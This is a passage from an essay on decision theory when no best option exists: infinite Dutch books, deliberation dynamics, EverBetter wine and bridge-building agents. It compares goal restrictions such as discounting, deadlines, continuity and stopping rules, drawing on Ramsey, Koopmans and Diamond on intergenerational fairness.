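Bets can produce the same pattern. In an example that Arntzenius and colleagues take from Vann McGee, Ivan offers to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes. Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if the first tails comes on toss 2, and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3. Each further bet loses twice the previous loss plus $2, or wins twice the previous gain plus $3.

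Every bet has a positive expected value, and the first N together have an expected value of 2 - 1/2^N dollars. But someone who takes them all is certain to lose $1. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for instance, she wins $9 on bet 2, loses $10 on bet 3, and neither wins nor loses anything on the other bets.

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and many treat accepting one as a sign of irrational beliefs. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that this inference fails for infinite sets of bets. It assumes that someone who finds each bet favourable must also find the whole set favourable, and Satan's apple shows that this isn't true of infinitely many deals. The same reply can be made to money pumps. Unless some theory of rationality specifies when Eve should stop swapping, her being exploitable in infinitely many steps doesn't prove that her preferences are irrational.

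### Deliberating about when to stop

Eve might avoid the trap by thinking harder about what she is likely to do. Suppose she takes pieces in order and her first refusal ends the offers. Let q_n be the probability she gives to taking piece n if she has taken all the earlier ones. As she deliberates, she compares the expected utilities of taking and refusing each piece, given her other probabilities, and shifts probability towards the better option.

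One standard model of this process is the replicator dynamics, from evolutionary theory. It adds a constant to make all utilities positive, then multiplies each option's probability by its expected utility divided by the average. If taking a piece is worth 11, refusing it is worth 10 and q_n is 0.5, the new q_n is 0.5 × 11/10.5, or about 0.524. A probability of 0 or 1 never changes.

Deliberation reaches an equilibrium when the probabilities stop changing, which can happen only if every q_n is 0 or 1. The proof uses the sum of Eve's chances of stopping, 1 - q_n, over all the pieces.

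If the sum is infinite, she is certain to stop eventually, no matter how many pieces she has taken. Taking the next piece is then always better, so every q_n strictly between 0 and 1 rises.

If the sum is finite, then after enough pieces she is almost certain never to stop. By then the remaining apple is worth very little compared with avoiding expulsion, so refusing is better, and any late q_n strictly between 0 and 1 falls. In an equilibrium, all the late q_n must therefore equal 1. If she is still uncertain about some earlier pieces, she is certain what she would do about every piece after the last of these, so she is certain either to stop later or never to stop. Taking that last uncertain piece is better in the first case and refusing it is better in the second, so its q_n changes too. In an equilibrium, she is therefore certain what she would do about every piece.

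Many equilibria remain, and they differ greatly in value. In one, Eve is certain to take every piece. In another, she is certain to take the first 20 pieces and refuse piece 21, but if she ever took piece 21, she would be certain to take all the rest. This gives her a utility of 0.999999, but she refuses piece 21 only because she is certain that she would never stop after it. If she thought she would refuse piece 22, taking piece 21 would be better.

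Eve should refuse a piece exactly when she would refuse no later one, and as with Donald, no pattern of choices fits this rule. Each of these equilibria therefore has the wrong probability for at least one piece, and that probability stays wrong only because the dynamics can't move a 0 or a 1. Deliberation of this kind can only preserve a certainty that Eve already has or has reached by some other route, so she can't use it to work out when to stop.

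### What to do with the wine

EverBetter wine has quality 1 - 1/t on day t. A strict maximiser must say that no option is permissible, because each is worse than another. This view is consistent, but it makes drinking on day 1,000 as impermissible as never drinking, and it puts the agent at fault for missing a best option that doesn't exist. A ranking like the one Arntzenius and colleagues propose at least puts day 1,000 far above never drinking. But it also puts each day above the one before, so it never gives the agent a reason to stop waiting.

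The alternative is to allow any option that is good enough. In the lectures *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote defends a general view of this kind, denying that rationality requires people to do the best they can for themselves. *We Are Optimizers* discusses a standard example, in which a house seller accepts a good price instead of holding out for the best one. She might do this to save time for other things, which would make her an optimiser overall. A genuine satisficer would accept the price even if she had no use for the time saved, and critics find it hard to see why that would be rational.

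This objection is weaker in the case of EverBetter wine because there is no best option for the satisficer to turn down. But it is also stronger, because waiting one more day has no downside and is certain to improve the wine, so she can't justify drinking today by the time or trouble it saves. Her theory must also require her to drink on the first day the wine is good enough, because if it only permitted this, she could keep putting it off forever.

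Pollock's own later theory has trouble with his puzzle. In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, Pollock (2003) argues that realistic agents rarely have optimal plans, because they can keep adding to any plan. For example, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first is slightly better, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still. Delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than that, and so on. Comparing only plans that cover every situation the agent could ever face would avoid this problem, but even an agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90.

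Pollock therefore wants agents to act on good plans and replace them when they find better ones. He distinguishes this from satisficing, in which an agent stays content with any plan that meets its threshold. Pollock's advice is sensible for a robot with limited time to think. But with EverBetter wine, an agent can always find a better plan by waiting one more day to drink. If it makes every improvement it notices, it will never open the bottle, so it needs to be content with a good enough plan, as Pollock says it shouldn't be.

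The remaining option is for the agent to choose a whole plan, such as drinking on day 1,000, and keep to it, which gets it 0.999. But when the day comes, the agent would do better by waiting once more, which is the objection Arntzenius and colleagues raise against Eve's non-binding plans.

The objection is weaker here than in Satan's apple. Eve can refuse a piece and still take infinitely many others, so no single refusal keeps her in the Garden. But drinking the wine ends the problem, so the agent doesn't need to control its later choices. It only has to compare drinking today with what will actually happen if it waits. If it knows that it would postpone forever, drinking today is better. An agent that waits forever therefore can't blame its inability to bind itself, because on any day from day 2 onwards it could have done better by drinking at once.

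If the agent could trust itself to drink tomorrow, though, waiting would be better. Like Donald, it can't find a pattern of choices in which each day's choice is best given the later ones. Keeping to its plans ends this regress, but to choose a plan it still needs some standard of what is good enough. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the choice to that of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good bales of hay and should pick one rather than starve. The comparison isn't exact, because the wine is better on day 1,001 than on day 1,000.

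## Should goals be restricted so that a best policy exists?

A designer can avoid these difficulties by giving an agent only goals that have a best policy. Several restrictions guarantee this, but each changes what the agent is trying to do. We can compare them by applying each one to the goal of eventually finishing a task and doing it well.

Suppose an agent is building a bridge and can declare it finished at any step. A bridge finished at step t is worth 1 - 1/t, and a bridge never finished is worth 0. These payoffs are the same as in the button example, so the goal as stated has no best policy.

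### One task under five restrictions

If the designer allows only continuous utility functions, the value of finishing at step t must approach the value of never finishing as t grows. She can meet this condition by giving endless work a value of 1, the same as a perfect bridge, but then the best policy is to work forever. Or she can make very late bridges nearly worthless, as discounting and deadlines do.

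With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent finishes the bridge at step 10 or 11, with a quality of about 0.9. Discounting becomes a problem when conditions outside the agent's control slow the work. If the ground is so soft that no bridge can be ready before step 1,000, a bridge of quality 0.999 has a discounted value of only about 0.00004, so the agent would give it up for an immediate reward of 0.0001.

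With a deadline at step 100, the agent finishes the bridge at step 100, with a quality of 0.99. But if a flood closes the site at that step, the agent has no reason to return at step 101, because a bridge finished after the deadline has no value.

Allowing only safety goals removes the word "eventually". Take the goal of finishing a bridge with a quality of at least 0.9, which means finishing at step 10 or later. The nearest safety goal is the smallest closed set of histories that contains this one. It adds a single history, the one in which the agent never finishes. The goal has become "don't finish before step 10", and an agent that does nothing satisfies it. ("Finish between steps 10 and 100" is also a safety goal, but only because it has a deadline.)

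A ranked list can combine some of these. Suppose the first priority is not to finish before step 10, and the second is the quality of the bridge, discounted with a factor of 0.9. Both priorities are upper semicontinuous, so a best policy exists, which is to finish at exactly step 10. Without the first priority, the agent would finish at step 4, with a quality of 0.75. The list lets the designer set a minimum quality separately from the pace of the work. But any gain on the first priority outweighs any gain on the second. If even a careful builder has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a substandard bridge, the agent never finishes, because an unfinished bridge carries no such risk.

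| Restriction | Version of the goal | When the agent finishes | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous utility | endless work counts as a perfect bridge | never | no bridge |
| Discounting | discount factor of 0.99 | step 10 or 11 | 0.9 or 0.909 |
| Fixed deadline | bridges after step 100 are worthless | step 100 | 0.99 |
| Safety goals only | never finish a bridge of quality below 0.9 | any step from 10 onwards, or never | at least 0.9, or no bridge |
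| Upper semicontinuity at every level | the same safety goal, then discounted quality (factor 0.9) | step 10 | 0.9 |

Only discounting, the deadline and the ranked list guarantee that the agent delivers a bridge. In each, the designer has added a number (a discount factor or a deadline) that wasn't part of the original goal.

The restriction on ranked lists also excludes some goals for which a best policy exists. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a common practical case: an agent whose first priority is to achieve some goal and whose second is to take as little time as possible. The restriction excludes this list because reaching a target isn't upper semicontinuous. But in a finite MDP where the agent can reach the target, it has a best policy, because the second priority discourages delay.

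### The case for ruling such goals out

Wyeth and Hutter restrict goals somewhat reluctantly. They think decision theory should allow as wide a class of utility functions as possible, and that a utility function users can specify may be useful for AI alignment. But they define their agent as a policy that maximises expected utility, so the definition describes no agent if no such policy exists. Requiring the utility function to be continuous guarantees that one exists. This still allows a large class of goals, which by their account includes those of Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, whose aim is to be surprised.

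Wyeth and Hutter also say that their agents must care about events at finite times, because goals about "tail events" commonly have no optimal policy. A tail event is one that no finite part of the history can affect, such as visiting a target infinitely often. This goal always has an optimal policy in a finite MDP, so the restriction is stricter than necessary for an agent that will only face finite MDPs. But they want an agent that can face any computable environment, so they can't rely on such simplifying assumptions.

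A second argument is about predicting what an agent will do. An agent with the original bridge goal might finish at step 100, finish at step 1,000,000 or work forever, depending on whether it replans, how far ahead it looks and when its calculation stops. The goal does not determine which of these happens, so two agents with the same goal, the same beliefs and unlimited computing power can end up with payoffs of 0.99 and 0. To predict an agent's behavior, a designer therefore has to study its planning procedure as well as its goal.

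This argument is weaker than it looks, because the designer can closely predict the payoff even though she can't predict the step. An agent that adopts a plan within 0.01 of optimal and carries it out will get at least 0.99, whichever plan it picks.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a more general reason to let such results influence the choice of goal. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, he considered how a planner should weigh the welfare of different generations. He thought the problem too unfamiliar for anyone to choose a criterion in advance, and suggested choosing between principles partly by their implications. A planner choosing this way would want to know if a principle leaves no plan optimal.

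### Bans as a last resort

Arntzenius and colleagues consider removing their puzzles by banning unbounded utilities, decisions with infinitely many options, and beliefs spread over infinitely many possibilities. They call this a "craven line of retreat" and would accept it only as a last resort. The bans seem ad hoc to them and would not explain what the puzzles have in common.

These bans also work poorly for the bridge. Requiring bounded utility doesn't rule it out, because its payoffs already lie between 0 and 1. Banning infinitely many options does, but it also rules out every discounted problem with an endless future, even though those problems have best policies.

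Upper semicontinuity does better on both counts, since several of the puzzles involve a failure of it. In one called Rouble Trouble, the Bank of Russia makes Donald infinitely many offers within an hour. Each time he accepts, he receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. If he accepts every offer, he has 9n roubles after n offers but none after all of them, because he has burned each rouble at some point. His wealth drops at the limit, as the value of the bridge does.

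But the condition doesn't cover every puzzle. In one that it doesn't cover, God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel gives each the same infinitesimal probability. Satan offers one bet for each planet. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n, and otherwise wins 1/2^n dollars. Every bet looks favourable, and the first N together look worth almost 1 - 1/2^N dollars. Yet if Gabriel takes them all, he is certain to lose more than $1.

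For any given planet, Gabriel's winnings are a continuous function of the bets he takes, because bets far beyond that planet's number are worth very little. The drop comes from his beliefs, which give each planet a negligible chance and all of them together a probability of 1, so restricting his goals would not help him.

Continuity can also conflict with what people care about. Under a continuous utility function, a flourishing civilisation that ends after enough steps is almost as good as one that lasts forever, however strictly we define "almost". For example, if the discount factor is 0.99 and every step is equally good, the first 459 steps contain more than 99% of the value of an endless future. Someone who thinks that the end of civilisation would be a great loss whenever it came can't have a continuous utility function.

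But her utility function can still be upper semicontinuous. Suppose an endless civilisation is worth 1, and one that ends after t steps is worth ½(1 - 1/t). Utility jumps up at the limit, from ½ to 1, and a best policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations. The example is an objection to requiring continuity, but not to requiring that a best policy exist. Upper semicontinuity excludes the opposite pattern, in which a civilisation does better the longer it postpones some benefit, but gains nothing if it postpones it forever.

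Wyeth and Hutter are also answering a different question from Arntzenius and colleagues. A designer can choose not to build an agent with a troublesome goal, but a theory of rational choice still has to provide some guidance for a person who already has one, such as the trustees whose fund grows every year.

### Ramsey's objection to discounting

Discounting is the most common restriction, and the oldest objection to it is that it is unfair to later times. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination.

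Without discounting, the total enjoyment of an endless future is usually infinite, so Ramsey measured something else. He called the highest rate of enjoyment that a nation can reach or approach "bliss", and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from bliss over all time. The best plan follows a simple rule:

(rate of saving) × (marginal utility of money) = bliss - (present rate of utility).

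In Ramsey's illustration, bliss is 8 units of utility and a family has an income of £500. If it spends £200, its utility is 3 and an extra pound is worth about 1/60 of a unit. The family is 5 units short of bliss, so it should save 5 ÷ (1/60) = £300. Ramsey admitted that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

In the second part of the paper he did examine discounting at a constant rate. In his example, utility counts for half as much after a hundred years and a quarter as much after two hundred. At that rate, about 0.7% a year, people living in a thousand years count for about a thousandth as much as people living now. He argued that the rate must be constant for successive generations to share the same preferences, which anticipates Strotz's result of 1955.

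### From continuity to impatience

Ramsey treated discounting as a moral mistake that a planner could simply avoid. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) started from a few postulates that don't mention impatience and derived a preference for having good things earlier, at least for broad classes of plans. A planner who rejects that preference must therefore reject at least one of the postulates.

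One postulate is continuity. As HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* states it, for any two numbers, one above a plan's score and one below it, all plans close enough to that plan must have scores between the two. Another is sensitivity, which requires that what happens in a period can affect a plan's score. A third is stationarity, which requires that if two plans have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which plan is better.

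Weighted sums show why these conditions lead to impatience, although Koopmans's argument is more general. Stationarity requires each period's weight to be the same multiple of the one before. If utility rises by a small amount ε in every period, the plan moves by only ε, measured by the largest change in any one period, but its score rises by ε times the sum of all the weights. Continuity therefore requires that sum to be finite. This happens only if the multiple is below 1, so later periods count for less.

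### Diamond's theorem

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, took up the conflict with fairness. A utility stream lists the utility of each generation, which we can take to be between 0 and 1. Three conditions on a ranking of streams can't all hold:

- Sensitivity: raising one generation's utility without lowering anyone else's makes the stream better.
- Equal treatment: exchanging the utilities of two generations leaves the stream equally good.
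- Continuity: if a sequence of streams converges, and each is at least as good as some fixed stream, so is the limit. The same holds with "at most as good".

Whether streams converge depends on the topology, which defines what counts as close. Diamond considered two topologies. In one, the product topology, streams converge if each generation's utility converges separately. This matches the notion of closeness for histories, where two histories are close if they share a long beginning, however they differ later.

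The proof for the product topology starts with the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, ... and moves the 1 to the second place, then the third, and so on. Equal treatment makes all these streams equally good. They converge to 0, 0, 0, ..., because every place eventually holds a 0. Continuity then requires the stream of zeros to be as good as 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., but sensitivity requires it to be worse.

This proof uses only upper semicontinuity, the half of continuity that stops value from dropping at a limit. Weakening continuity to upper semicontinuity therefore doesn't remove the conflict.

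Diamond's other notion of distance is the largest difference in any one generation's utility. The streams in the proof above no longer converge, since each is at distance 1 from the stream of zeros. But a different pair of streams gives the same result:

1, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, ...

0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8, ...

After the first place, both streams list all the fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, in the same order. Sensitivity implies that the upper stream is better. If we rearrange its first four entries as 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 1, each is 1/4 above the corresponding entry of the lower stream, and all later entries are the same. Rearranging the first eight entries in the same way reduces the difference to 1/8, rearranging the first sixteen reduces it to 1/16, and so on. Equal treatment implies that every rearrangement is as good as the upper stream. The rearrangements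 converge to the lower stream, so continuity implies that the upper and lower streams are equally good, which contradicts sensitivity.

Continuity in this second sense doesn't guarantee a best policy. Ranking streams by the supremum of their entries is continuous in this sense and treats all generations equally. But the button example still has no best policy under this ranking, because later presses give larger rewards.

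In the button example, equal treatment and sensitivity together rule out a best choice of when, or whether, to press, even without any assumption about continuity. Pressing at step t gives a stream with 1 - 1/t in place t and zeros elsewhere. By equal treatment, moving that reward to place t + 1 leaves the stream equally good, and by sensitivity, raising it to 1 - 1/(t + 1) makes the stream better. So pressing one step later is always better, and never pressing is worse than pressing at step 2.

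| Ranking | Treats all times equally | Notices every single improvement | Best step to press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, factor 0.9 | no | yes | 4 |
| Long-run average | yes | no | all tie, including never |
| Total shortfall from 1 per step | yes | no | all tie, including never |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | none |

Ramsey's method belongs in the third row because a shortfall is a cost, and total costs can't produce a harmful drop at the limit. But the method can't distinguish between plans whose total shortfall is infinite, and in the button example every plan has an infinite total shortfall. It worked for Ramsey because he assumed an economy that could approach bliss fast enough to keep the total finite.

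### Growing populations

In his later paper, Koopmans looked for the best growth path in a model with an increasing population. Adding up welfare per head, he found that zero was the lowest discount rate for which a best path exists. A planner can therefore treat generations equally in this model. But if she wants to treat people equally, she must give larger generations more weight, which amounts to a negative discount rate. It is then always better to wait longer before enjoying the results of an early sacrifice.

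In a simplified case, the population grows by 1% a year, and a sacrifice now provides one year of extra welfare for everyone alive in whichever year the planner chooses. Waiting a century makes the total benefit 2.7 times as large, because more people share in it. Each further year of waiting adds another 1%, but if the planner waits forever, nobody benefits, so no choice is best. Koopmans concluded that an endless future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

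Koopmans and Fisher disagreed about this in the published discussion, where Fisher said he was disturbed by the conclusions Koopmans wanted to draw. One can also reject the infinite horizon instead of the moral principle. Economists adopted infinite horizons largely for convenience, since any finite horizon is arbitrary, and a convenience that leaves a problem without a solution is a poor reason to abandon a moral principle. But a finite horizon only makes the difficulty milder. In the simplified case, the best plan is to wait until year 1,000 if the horizon is 1,000 years, and until year 2,000 if it is 2,000 years.

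A better solution is to account for the risk of extinction. If humanity has at least a 1% chance of dying out each year, the expected number of people who benefit no longer grows with delay, and the planner should take the benefit at once. Later people then count for less only because they are less likely to exist. Ramsey excluded such risks by assumption, though he called wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected. But this solution depends on the actual risks, which the planner can't choose.

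### Keeping the goal and adding a stopping rule

A designer can also leave the goal unchanged and specify separately when the agent should stop looking for a better plan. The goal still ranks a bridge finished at step 1,000 above one finished at step 100, but a second instruction requires the agent to adopt a plan whose value is within 0.01 of the supremum and keep to it.

One objection is that this only replaces one arbitrary choice with another. The designer has to choose a margin instead of a discount factor or a deadline, and a smaller margin always gives a better bridge.

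The choice is still arbitrary, but its effects are easier to control. A margin of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.01 in every problem with a finite optimal value, if the agent carries out its plan. The loss from a discount factor of 0.99 depends on the problem. It was about 0.1 for the bridge, but an agent that takes a gamble instead of a slow and certain route loses half its chance of success. If a flood closes the site on the planned day, an agent whose policy is near-optimal after every history will finish the bridge later, but an agent with a deadline will not.

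A separate margin also shows which part of the design reflects the designer's values and which part is there to make the agent act. With a discount factor, the two are hard to tell apart, because a planner who discounts at 0.7% a year might believe that later people matter less, or might only want her problem to have a solution.

The separate rule has its own drawbacks. The agent must know the optimal value, or at least a good bound on it, and must be able to keep to a plan when a better one is available. It also cannot leave the matter to be settled later. In the same discussion, Koopmans described a planner who would sacrifice some immediate satisfaction to keep more options open, and said that the idea was hard to formalise. In the button example, an agent that values keeping its options open has one more reason to wait.

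The objection is also partly right. A designer who picks a larger margin to save time could add a penalty for waiting to the goal instead. If time doesn't matter to her, she has no reason to prefer any margin over a smaller one.
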